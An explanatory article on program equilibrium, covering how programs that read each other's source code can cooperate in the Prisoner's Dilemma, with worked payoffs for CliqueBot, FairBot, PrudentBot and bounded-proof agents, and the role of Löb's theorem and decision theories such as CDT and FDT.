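# Cooperation between agents that read each other's source code, and predictors that judge an agent by its type

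## Programs that read each other's code: the game and the terms

In a program game, each player writes a computer program that chooses their move. Before choosing, each program receives the full text of the other player's program, and its move can depend on what that text contains. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gave the field its central definition, although game theorists had considered players that exchange their code since the 1980s, as *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) points out. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, standard theory predicts that two rational players will defect, although both would do better if they both cooperated. Most of the interest in program games comes from the result that such programs can cooperate there, even in a single encounter with no reputation at stake and nobody to enforce a promise.

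Tennenholtz was thinking of software agents on the Internet, such as the simple proxies that bid for users in eBay auctions. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) adds human institutions, since one company can read another's bylaws. In Filan's podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the further example of a charity that publishes the code of the AI system that manages its donations. Individual people can't be inspected like this, which is probably why most game theorists have given the setting little attention.

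### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Tennenholtz illustrates it with two programmers who must each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both gain if both do it, but each gains most if only the other does. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed the puzzle at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker gave it its name and the story about two prisoners, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

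All the worked examples here use the following payoffs, with the row player's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 whatever the other player does, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperating. If both players reason this way, they each get 0 when they could have had 2. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of moves where neither player would gain by changing just their own move.

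Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, whatever the other player does.

The dominance argument depends on the assumption that the other player's move stays fixed while a player compares the two options. This is uncontroversial in the ordinary game, because neither player sees anything of the other before moving.

### Choosing a program instead of a move

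Tennenholtz starts from the fact, which he credits to John von Neumann, that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that it or any other program can read and compare with something else. A program can therefore contain an instruction such as "if the other program's text is such-and-such, cooperate".

This gives the game two levels of choice. Two designers, Anna and Ben, each submit a program without having seen the other's. The programs then read each other's code and choose the moves, and Anna and Ben receive the payoffs. Critch and colleagues write G for the game that the programs play and G′ for the game that the designers play. If Anna submits program *a* and Ben submits program *b*, then *a*(*b*) is the move that *a* returns after reading *b*, and the outcome is the pair (*a*(*b*), *b*(*a*)).

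Every program has to return a move, whatever code it reads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two programs that would probably loop for ever when paired, because each is written to work out what the other does and then do the opposite. Tennenholtz rules out such cases by using a simple programming language without loops.

The simplest programs ignore their opponent's code. CooperateBot always returns "cooperate" and DefectBot always returns "defect". Many other programs also cooperate, but only with some opponents. When CooperateBot meets DefectBot, CooperateBot's designer gets −1 and DefectBot's designer gets 3. If these were the only two programs available, the program game would be the same as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and both designers would submit DefectBot.

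Handing the choice to a program makes a strategic difference only when the other program reads the code and responds to it. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld gives the example of a program that runs in circles ten times and then cooperates, which is strategically the same as cooperating.

Suppose Anna's and Ben's programs cooperate with each other, so each designer gets 2, and Anna considers submitting DefectBot instead. If Ben's program is CooperateBot, it still cooperates and Anna gets 3, a gain of 1. But if Ben's program cooperates with her present program and defects when it reads DefectBot, her switch also changes his program's move, and she gets 0, a loss of 2.

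Anna's program *a* appears twice in (*a*(*b*), *b*(*a*)), once as the program that moves and once as the text that Ben's program reads. If Anna switches programs, both the row and the column of the table can therefore change. The dominance argument for defecting fails because it compares only payoffs in the same column.

A pair of programs (*a*, *b*) is a *program equilibrium* if neither designer would gain by submitting a different program. No alternative *a*′ gives Anna a higher payoff at (*a*′(*b*), *b*(*a*′)) than she gets at (*a*(*b*), *b*(*a*)), and the same must hold for Ben. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, calls the designers' choice of programs a "meta-game", and a program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this meta-game.

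Tennenholtz proved that the Prisoner's Dilemma has a program equilibrium in which both sides cooperate. His example was a program, later called CliqueBot, that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two DefectBots are also a program equilibrium, since no program can earn more than 0 against DefectBot. Two CooperateBots are not, since either designer could switch to DefectBot and collect 3. Readable code therefore allows a stable cooperative outcome but doesn't guarantee that designers will reach it.

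It also matters that the program is final. A person who announces "I'll cooperate if you will" may still reconsider when the time comes to act, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why anyone should expect a player to carry out a visible intention if the player would do better by ignoring it. Once a program is submitted, its designer cannot step in. The encyclopedia associates this approach with the philosopher Peter Danielson, who treats a conditional strategy as an algorithm that defines a kind of player and then asks which kind would be best to build.

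### Predictors and decision theories

Ben's program is a predictor when it reads Anna's and acts on what hers will do. Here, a predictor is any person or program that acts on a forecast of an agent's choice. Philosophers have argued about predictors for decades, mostly through Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent who may take both of two boxes or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. At that accuracy, agents who take only box B average $990,000 and agents who take both average $11,000. Yet whatever box B already contains, taking both boxes yields $1,000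 more than taking only box B.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best causal effects. Nothing the agent does now can alter what is in box B, so a CDT agent takes both boxes. It also defects against a copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because its move doesn't cause the copy's move and defecting yields 1 more whatever the copy does.

Under timeless, updateless and functional decision theory (TDT, UDT and FDT), an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever someone runs or predicts that procedure. Such an agent takes only box B. It also cooperates with a copy of itself, because the same procedure produces both moves and the agent only has to compare 2 each if both cooperate with 0 each if both defect.

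The decision theories in this family differ in what the agent chooses. In Yudkowsky's TDT, the agent chooses an act, given what it knows at the time. In UDT, it chooses a whole policy, which *Updateless Decision Theory* describes as the best mapping from observations to actions across the possible histories of the world. Wei Dai sketched the idea in 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, where he imagined an agent that can read its own source code and must choose an output for the input it has received. In FDT, which Yudkowsky and Soares formulated later, the agent asks which output of its own decision function would have the best results.

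David Lewis argued in 1979 that a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of oneself has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Cooperating corresponds to putting a million dollars in the other player's box, and defecting corresponds to keeping a thousand for oneself. Replacing the million with 3 and the thousand with 1, then subtracting 1 from every total, gives the payoff table above.

Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz, a critic of FDT, holds that taking both boxes is the rational choice when both are transparent, even though most people who take only one leave much richer.

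This dispute matters less to the designers of programs, because Anna submits her code before Ben's program reads it, and her choice of code therefore has a causal effect on what Ben's program does. A designer who reasons by CDT can willingly submit a program that cooperates under the right conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent would gladly bind herself to take one box if she were offered the chance before the prediction. The theories recommend different choices when an agent that has not bound itself in advance must decide after the prediction has been made.

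### What "type" can mean

A program that responds to other programs' code has to sort them into those it will cooperate with and those it won't. An agent's *type* is the class an observer assigns it to. The word is confusing because people use it for at least three different things.

- **Same text.** Two programs belong to one type if they match character for character.
- **Same conduct.** Two programs belong to one type if they make the same moves against the same opponents, however their designers wrote them.
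- **Same decision procedure.** Two programs belong to one type if they reach their moves by the same method, for instance if both apply CDT.

A longer program could take the payoff table as data, work out the best move by CDT and return it. With the payoffs above, it would find that defection dominates and defect against everyone, so in this game it behaves exactly as DefectBot does. Its text is different, and so is its procedure, since DefectBot doesn't calculate anything.

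If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator drops from 3 to 1, and the payoff for mutual defection drops from 0 to −2, cooperation becomes the dominant choice (2 beats 1 against a cooperator, and −1 beats −2 against a defector). The calculating program then cooperates, while DefectBot still defects. "Same conduct" therefore always means the same conduct over some range of situations, and anyone who sorts agents by conduct has to say which range.

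The same decision procedure can produce different moves against different opponents. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), an FDT agent cooperates with its FDT twin and defects against a CDT agent. An observer who saw only one of these encounters could easily mistake the FDT agent for a CooperateBot or a DefectBot.

Two agents' procedures can also be only partly alike. The same paper considers two agents whose decisions are 80% correlated, so that whatever an FDT agent chooses, the other makes the same choice with probability 0.8. With the payoffs used here, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1.4 on average, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The FDT agent therefore cooperates, as it would whenever the probability of a match is above two thirds.

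Much of the disagreement in this field is about which of these features a program should respond to. Tennenholtz's program compares texts. Barasz and colleagues object that this excludes programs that differ only in how they are written, so they base cooperation on what one program can prove about the other's behaviour. Their FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program cooperates with it. In Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), programs run one another instead of searching for proofs. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer say that one advantage of simulation is that it treats two programs the same if they act the same. A predictor could also respond to an agent's decision procedure, but Yudkowsky and Soares consider a problem unfair if it rewards or punishes agents for their procedure rather than for what they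 decide.

The other main disagreement is about disguise. Designers who know which feature earns cooperation have a reason to add it to their programs, so it matters a great deal whether a program can have that feature and still defect. Oesterheld told Filan about a tournament from around 2014 in which many entries searched the opponent's code for particular words. As he remembered it, the winner included the right words and defected anyway. Requiring the entire text to match would have stopped that trick, but it would also have excluded a program that really did cooperate if its author had added a single comment.

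## Cooperating with a program whose code matches one's own

CliqueBot follows the oldest rule for program games, and it needs only a single comparison to do so.

```
CliqueBot(other_text):
    if other_text == my_text:
        return "cooperate"
    else:
        return "defect"
```

Suppose Anna and Ben both submit this text. The two files match, so both programs cooperate and each designer gets 2. If Anna submits anything else, Ben's program finds a mismatch and defects. She then gets 0 if her program defects and −1 if it cooperates, so even her best deviation leaves her 2 worse off. The same holds for Ben, so two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium. Tennenholtz's proof is about as short, and it works for any Prisoner's Dilemma because mutual defection always gives each player less than mutual cooperation.

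The table below shows what the designer of the row program gets. The "respaced" CliqueBot is CliqueBot with one extra space in its source code.

| | CliqueBot | Respaced CliqueBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Respaced CliqueBot** | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| **CooperateBot** | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **DefectBot** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

CliqueBot never earns less than 0, since it cooperates only with a program that cooperates back. It decides by comparing two files character by character, which takes little time and always finishes, however complicated the programs are.

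The best argument for exact matching is that nobody can fake a match. Two identical programs make the same move when they receive the same input, and two CliqueBots receive the same input because each reads the other's identical text. So if the text shown is the text that runs, nobody can write a program that passes Ben's check and then defects.

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compares cooperating with a program whose code matches one's own to the green-beard effect in biology. A gene might give its carriers a visible label, such as a green beard, and also make them help anyone else who has it. Mutants that had the beard but didn't help could exploit the others. In Howard's model the label is the gene itself, so a mutant can't lose the helpfulness and keep the label.

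### From McAfee to Tennenholtz

Howard, who worked at the London School of Economics, wanted to make sense of an argument that Anatol Rapoport had tentatively put forward in 1966. Rapoport reasoned that two fully rational players facing the same situation should reach the same decision. Each can then rule out the outcomes where their moves differ, and mutual cooperation is the better of the two that remain.

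Howard replaced the assumption that the players know each other to be rational with the assumption that they know each other's programs. He took this idea from K. G. Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode their programs) written on their foreheads. In Howard's imaginary tournament, players can recognise each other's types but not individuals, and programs with the same text are of the same type. His program MIRROR cooperates only with its own type.

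Howard imagined five MIRRORs and five programs that always defect, each playing every other program once. Under his payoffs, where mutual defection is worth 1, each MIRROR scores 13 and each defector 9. With the payoffs used here, each MIRROR would score 8, all from the other four MIRRORs, and each defector would score 0. He also argued that a small group of invaders would do badly in a population of MIRRORs and die out.

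Just before his paper went to print, Howard discovered that R. P. McAfee of the University of Western Ontario had independently found the self-recognising program and applied it to the Prisoner's Dilemma in an unpublished 1984 article, "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions". Tennenholtz used the same program again in 2004 and proved a general theorem. Cooper and colleagues also trace the setting to section 10.4 of a 1998 book by Ariel Rubinstein, and they refer readers to that section when they state Tennenholtz's theorem. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld estimates that people reinvented the setting about three times after 1984 and says that all the early papers found this program.

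A different Howard, Nigel Howard, had studied conditional strategies by 1971. If one player's strategy is "do the same as you" and the other's is "do the opposite of you", no pair of moves satisfies both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he avoided such contradictions with a hierarchy of games. At each new level, one player's strategy can depend on the other player's strategies at the level below. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium at the third level, but the two players have different roles there, and the theory doesn't determine who takes which role. CliqueBots don't need a hierarchy because each responds to the other's source code, not its move.

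### How a program can check for its own text

The term `my_text` in the pseudocode looks circular, because a program can't contain a full quoted copy of itself. That copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. Tennenholtz avoids this problem by making "my program" a built-in term of his programming language. Howard shows that a program can refer to its own text without such a term.

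His English version is a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. A reader who follows them checks that a proposed text begins with the quoted words, and that the rest of it is those words again in quotation marks. Only the English version itself passes both checks. The quotation covers just the first part, but the reader can check the whole text by using it twice.

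Howard also wrote this as a BASIC program of 37 lines. The first 18 are instructions, the next 18 store those instructions as data, and the last is "END". The program goes through its stored lines twice. On the first pass, it compares them with the opening lines of the other program. On the second, it puts the word "DATA" in front of each stored line and compares the results with the lines that follow.

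### Which outcomes matching programs can sustain

Matching can support many outcomes besides full cooperation. Tennenholtz proved that the payoffs designers can get in a program equilibrium are exactly the feasible and individually rational ones. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem, after similar results for repeated games.

Payoffs are *feasible* here if the players can produce them, on average, by each choosing a move or randomising independently. They are *individually rational* if each player gets at least their minimax value, the lowest payoff that the others can hold a player to when that player responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this value is 0, because a player who faces a defector can always defect too.

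Suppose Anna's program cooperates with probability *p* and Ben's with probability *q*. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, so Anna's average payoff is 3*q* − *p* and Ben's is 3*p* − *q*. Both are at least 0 as long as neither probability is more than three times the other. If Anna's program always cooperates and Ben's does so half the time, she gets 0.5 and he gets 2.5. Tennenholtz's theorem implies that some pair of programs forms a program equilibrium with these unequal payoffs.

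To achieve it, both designers submit a single text that contains both parts:

1. The text lists each player's part in the agreed outcome, together with the moves that would hold each player to their minimax value.
2. When a copy runs, it looks up whether it is playing for Anna or for Ben, and it compares the other program's text with its own.
3. If the texts match, it plays its own part. If they don't, it plays the punishment.

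Anna's copy therefore cooperates while Ben's randomises. If Anna submits a different program, Ben's copy defects for certain and she gets at most 0, which is worse than 0.5. In a game with more players, all the others punish the player whose program text differs. In some games this may lower the punishers' own payoffs, but the programs do it anyway because their designers can no longer step in.

Identical text therefore does not guarantee equal treatment. Because the theorem allows so many ways to divide the gains, the designers have to agree on a division as well as on the program's exact text.

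Tennenholtz's theorem covers programs without loops. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* allows general programs, reduces players' payoffs according to the computing time they use, and proves a more general folk theorem.

### Commitment devices

Because Tennenholtz's programs randomise separately, they cannot achieve some good outcomes. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, describe a game in which each player either fights or relinquishes. If both fight, they get 2 each. If both relinquish, they get nothing. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. Tossing a coin to decide who fights would give each player 5 on average. If the players randomise separately, the highest equal average payoff is 3.125 each, which they get when each fights with probability 5/8.

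Kalai and colleagues close this gap with jointly controlled lotteries, where both sides contribute to a random draw that neither can bias. In a simple version, each player submits a randomly chosen 0 or 1. Anna fights if the digits match, and Ben fights if they differ. As long as Ben picks his digit at random, Anna cannot change the odds. Critch and colleagues point out that Tennenholtz's programs can randomise as they run, while in Kalai and colleagues' model the designers randomise when they choose their devices, and the devices themselves are deterministic.

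Two players can reach any feasible and individually rational payoffs in this way, including those that require a shared lottery. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, a shared lottery is unnecessary because the players can achieve the same average payoffs by randomising separately.

Kalai and colleagues also extend the idea beyond computer programs. Their *commitment device* is anything that fixes a player's move in response to the other player's device, such as a contract, an agent or a newspaper advertisement. It must respond to the other device itself, not to the move that device produces. Otherwise two shops could each promise to undercut the other by $50, and no pair of prices would keep both promises.

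In their divorce example, each spouse can hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, they get the cooperative outcome, and neither gains by switching. A flexible lawyer is much like CliqueBot, except that the lawyer doesn't need to compare source code, because the example assumes that lawyers know each other's types.

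The devices are also voluntary. Either spouse can decline to hire a lawyer and make their own move, which the other spouse's lawyer can't see in advance. With the payoffs used here, a spouse who did this against a flexible lawyer would get at most 0, so this option doesn't undo the cooperation.

### When the texts differ

The main weakness of exact matching, as Howard himself saw, is that trivial differences in code prevent cooperation. Anyone can add a few spaces to his BASIC program, adjust the stored lines to match, and get a new program that recognises only exact copies of itself. The result is a population of types that each cooperate with their own members and defect against the others, "although the differences between types are minute". Howard added that this also happens in the real world. In Oesterheld's example, a designer writes "if the two programs are different, defect, else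 cooperate", which is the same rule with its two clauses reversed, so the programs no longer match.

When CliqueBot meets a copy of itself with different spacing, both designers get 0, although each was ready to cooperate. This pair isn't an equilibrium, since either designer would gain 2 by adopting the other's text. But if both switch, their programs still don't match. If there are 100 equally natural wordings and each designer picks one at random, their programs match 1% of the time and each designer gets 0.02 on average.

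Matching also favours whichever wording is already common, regardless of its merits. If 90 copies of CliqueBot and 10 of the respaced version all meet one another once, each original earns 178 from the other 89 originals, and each respaced copy earns 18 from the other 9 respaced copies.

Designers can make their programs match by agreeing on the text beforehand. Oesterheld thinks this is sometimes feasible, because one designer can show the other a program and propose that they both submit it. They don't need to trust each other, because if Ben expects Anna to submit the agreed text, his best reply is to submit it too. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, his best reply is to defect even if he expects Anna to keep a promise to cooperate. Oesterheld thinks matching is much harder when people write their programs independently, perhaps years apart, and the programs do many other things besides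 play this game. Critch and colleagues call the exact-copy check "fairly trivial" and cite the view of LaVictoire and colleagues that it is too fragile for practical use.

That verdict seems right for independently written programs, but less so for copies of the same software, which match without negotiation. However, Howard counts any stored data that a program uses as part of the program, so two copies that have stored records of different past games are no longer the same type.

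He suggested comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs could then differ in every other respect, and could keep any records as long as they didn't use those records when playing this game. This is less simple than exact matching, because a program might contain the right subroutine but never call it. The checker therefore has to work out how the rest of the other program runs.

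A program could also accept several texts. Howard notes that two different programs could be written to recognise each other, even if neither recognises itself. But each program has to accept the other's text. If Anna extends her CliqueBot to accept Ben's ordinary CliqueBot as well, her program's text changes, so Ben's no longer finds a match. His program defects while hers cooperates, and she gets −1. Mikio Nakayama, an economist at Keio University, generalised Howard's program to a "kinship-recognizing" one that also cooperates with similar programs, and proved that such programs exist. Designers would presumably still have to agree on a definition of kinship.

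When CliqueBot and its respaced twin read CliqueBot's text, CliqueBot cooperates and the twin defects, so the two programs don't behave identically. Filan made the same point to Oesterheld about the version with reversed clauses. A test that required the same conduct towards every opponent would therefore separate them, just as text matching does. To cooperate with both, a program has to check the narrower question of whether the other program will cooperate with it.

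## Cooperating when the other's cooperation can be proved

Barasz and colleagues designed FairBot to answer that question by looking for a proof.

```
FairBot(other_program):
    if PA proves "other_program cooperates with FairBot":
        return "cooperate"
    else:
        return "defect"
```

PA stands for Peano Arithmetic, a standard system of axioms and rules for reasoning about whole numbers. It can express statements about programs because a number can encode a program's text, and running the program is then a calculation with numbers. FairBot's code has to refer to itself, which it can do with the same trick as Howard's BASIC program.

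The proof that CooperateBot cooperates is short, because its code returns "cooperate" whatever it reads. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so both designers get 2. No proof exists that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot defects and both designers get 0.

A proof system is *sound* if everything it proves is true. If PA is sound, as mathematicians generally assume, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because it would first need a proof of the false statement that the program cooperates, so FairBot's designer never gets −1.

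Suppose Ben submits FairBot. Anna can get 3 only if her program defects while his cooperates, and soundness rules this out. If his program cooperates, so does hers, and she gets 2. If his defects, she gets at most 0. Her best reply is any program that provably cooperates with FairBot, however she writes it.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

It's far from obvious that another FairBot is such a program. Each FairBot cooperates only after proving that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first. Mutual cooperation looks consistent, because each would then have a true statement to prove, but so does mutual defection, because there would then be no such statement.

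Barasz and colleagues settle the matter with a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "PA proves P". The theorem is:

> If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

In words, if PA proves that a statement would be true if it were provable, then PA proves the statement itself.

Critch illustrates how odd this is with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture. It seems safe to say that if PA proves the hypothesis, the hypothesis is true. But if PA could prove this if-then statement, it could also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis is false. So in general, PA can't prove that its own proofs are reliable.

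With FairBots, □P → P holds for a different reason. Their code makes them cooperate if there is a proof that they cooperate, so the implication follows from the code alone, without any assumption about whether proofs are reliable. The logician Raymond Smullyan told a similar story about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it, and used Löb's theorem to argue that the cure must work.

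Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates with the first". The code gives A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A. The derivation needs only one direction of each:

1. □B → A and □A → B. Each FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the other does.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). This combines the two parts of line 1.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). A proof that both cooperate also yields a proof that each does.
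4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. A ∧ B. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

PA proves each of the first four lines, as the theorem requires. It therefore proves A ∧ B, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. Barasz and the same five colleagues also wrote a workshop paper on this work, *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014).

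A similar argument for mutual defection fails at line 1. FairBot defects because it has found no proof that the other cooperates, not because it has found a proof that the other defects. A proof of defection rules out a proof of cooperation only if PA is consistent (never proves a contradiction), and Gödel showed that PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

Löb's theorem avoids the endless chain of "I prove that you prove that I prove" by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let Ψ be the sentence "if Ψ is provable, then P", or □Ψ → P. If PA proves Ψ, it also proves □Ψ, because checking a proof is a routine calculation. PA can then combine Ψ with □Ψ to prove P. This establishes □Ψ → □P. Combining this with the theorem's assumption, □P → P, gives □Ψ → P. This is Ψ itself, so PA proves Ψ, and therefore also □Ψ and P.

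The derivation does not require the two FairBots to have the same source code. They can be written in different programming languages and can even search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as both systems can prove everything provable in some shared system that is strong enough for the argument. Barasz and colleagues note that this works even for some pairs of systems that contradict each other.

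Critch thinks the result is a problem for causal decision theory. If two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment, neither's move affects the other's, so by causal reasoning either would gain 1 by printing "defect". Critch replies that no program ever defects while FairBot cooperates, because a program that printed "defect" would have different code, and FairBot would find no proof of its cooperation. A causal decision theorist can accept this as advice on which code to submit and still deny that it shows what would be rational for a program already running to print.

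### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 2 against CooperateBot, where DefectBot would get 3. Barasz and colleagues regard this as wasteful, and they designed PrudentBot to avoid it.

```
PrudentBot(other_program):
    if PA proves "other_program cooperates with PrudentBot"
       and PA+1 proves "other_program defects against DefectBot":
        return "cooperate"
    else:
        return "defect"
```

PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails the check on DefectBot because it cooperates with everyone, including DefectBot.

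| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against all four programs. Like FairBot, it cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates, so its designer never gets −1 either.

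PrudentBot's check on DefectBot needs a system stronger than PA. When PrudentBot meets FairBot, for example, it has to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot does so because PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so it would be inconsistent if it also proved that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that PA has no proof of cooperation therefore requires assuming that PA is consistent. PA can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot uses PA+1, which has it as an axiom.

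If PrudentBot used PA for both checks, it could not prove that FairBot, or another PrudentBot, defects against DefectBot, so it would defect against both. With PA+1, this check succeeds, and PA can confirm that it succeeds by verifying the proof. Each agent then cooperates if PA proves that the other does, as with two FairBots, so Löb's theorem again gives mutual cooperation.

PrudentBot and FairBot belong to a family of programs that Barasz and colleagues call *modal agents*. A modal agent's moves depend only on what it can prove about the other program's moves against it and against certain simpler programs, so it treats two programs alike if they provably make the same moves against every opponent. CliqueBot can treat such programs differently. A program that is worded differently but still checks for CliqueBot's original text makes exactly the same moves as CliqueBot, yet CliqueBot defects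 against it.

An agent that responds to conduct can still sort others by type. CooperateBot and FairBot would both cooperate with PrudentBot, but PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot and cooperates with FairBot because of how each would treat a third program. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent needs such a check to treat the two this way. If it considers only the other program's move towards itself and provably cooperates with FairBot, it also cooperates with CooperateBot. PA proves that both will cooperate with it, so it can't tell them apart.

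Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to defend exploiting a program that cooperates with everyone, which may seem unkind. Someone with a cold would rather stay at home than infect their friends. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, where it might cause an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, and nobody would infect their friends to return its cooperation. They add that the case would be different if the virus could predict its host's behaviour and respond to it. It would also be different if the host cared about the welfare of viruses, but then the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Their defence seems fair, provided the payoffs already include any concern that a designer has for the other side.

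Critch and colleagues suggest another reason to want PrudentBots. They might drive CooperateBots out of a population, and without CooperateBots to exploit, it would be harder for DefectBots to survive.

Still, no program, including PrudentBot, is the best against every opponent. TrollBot, another of Barasz and colleagues' examples, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot get 0. Barasz and colleagues don't expect to meet a TrollBot in practice, but they admit that they have no formal reason to set it aside.

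Two programs that make the same moves against every opponent can still score differently. JustBot, also from their paper, cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. FairBot cooperates on the same condition, so the two always make the same moves. FairBot gets 2 against an opponent that cooperates with FairBot's exact text and defects against everything else. JustBot also cooperates with this opponent, but its text is different, so the opponent defects and JustBot gets −1. No modal agent could exploit JustBot this way, but a program that checks its opponent's text can.

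### Limiting the length of the proof

FairBot as described can't run on a real computer, because it could search forever if no proof exists. Barasz and colleagues avoid this by treating their agents as formulas of arithmetic, which are true or false whether or not anyone finishes a search. They say that versions with bounded proofs should behave the same way. Critch and colleagues were less sure that existing results in logic covered all the modal agents.

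DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") examines only proofs of up to *k* characters. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") swaps cooperation and defection.

```
DupocBot(k):  cooperate if some proof of at most k characters
              shows that the other program cooperates with me;
              otherwise defect

CupodBot(k):  defect if some proof of at most k characters
              shows that the other program defects against me;
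              otherwise cooperate
```

Both always return a move, since there are only finitely many texts to check, but the length limit can change which move. Critch and colleagues point out that with a limit of 10 characters, CupodBot cooperates with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With a limit of a billion characters (around 200,000 pages), it finds a proof and defects.

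By soundness, DupocBot is never exploited, so its designer never gets −1. For the same reason, CupodBot never exploits anyone, so its designer never gets 3. CupodBot looks friendlier, and one might expect two CupodBots to cooperate and two DupocBots to defect. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DupocBots would do, about 95% guessed that they would defect. Most assumed that a proof of cooperation would need to contain a proof about a proof about a proof, and so could never fit within a finite limit.

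They were wrong, because Löb's theorem has a version for proofs of limited length. Critch proved it in his 2016 preprint, which the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published in 2019 under a different title. Let p(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*, such as "DupocBot(*k*) cooperates with itself". Suppose the proof system can show that, for all *k* above some threshold, p(*k*) is true if it has a proof of at most *k* characters. Then p(*k*) has such a proof for all large enough *k*.

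The proof fits because it doesn't become much longer as *k* grows. One general argument of fixed length covers every large *k*, and applying it to a particular *k* mainly requires writing that number down, which takes only 40 binary digits for a trillion. Once *k* is large enough, the proof is therefore shorter than the limit. Critch's theorem also holds for much tighter limits, as long as they grow sufficiently faster than the logarithm of *k*.

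Two DupocBots meet the theorem's condition because their code makes them cooperate when there is a short enough proof of cooperation. For large *k*, such a proof exists, both programs find it, and each designer gets 2. The same argument applies to two CupodBots, with defection in place of cooperation. A short enough proof of defection makes CupodBot defect, so for large *k* that proof exists and each designer gets 0. In both cases, the programs make the move that needs a proof rather than their default move.

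Critch also covers pairs of programs that differ from each other. He calls a program *G-fair* if it cooperates whenever there is a short enough proof that the other program will. The limit on the proof's length is higher for longer opponents. Any two G-fair programs cooperate with each other if their limits are large enough and increase fast enough. Critch and colleagues also describe a program that looks for a proof that the other cooperates with probability at least *q* and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability *q*. When two such programs with *q* = 0.9 meet, both cooperate at least 80% of the time.

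All these programs reward only cooperation they can verify. DupocBot, for example, defects against any program whose code is too tangled to analyse within the limit, even if that program would have cooperated. Critch and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it gives designers a reason to write code that others can check.

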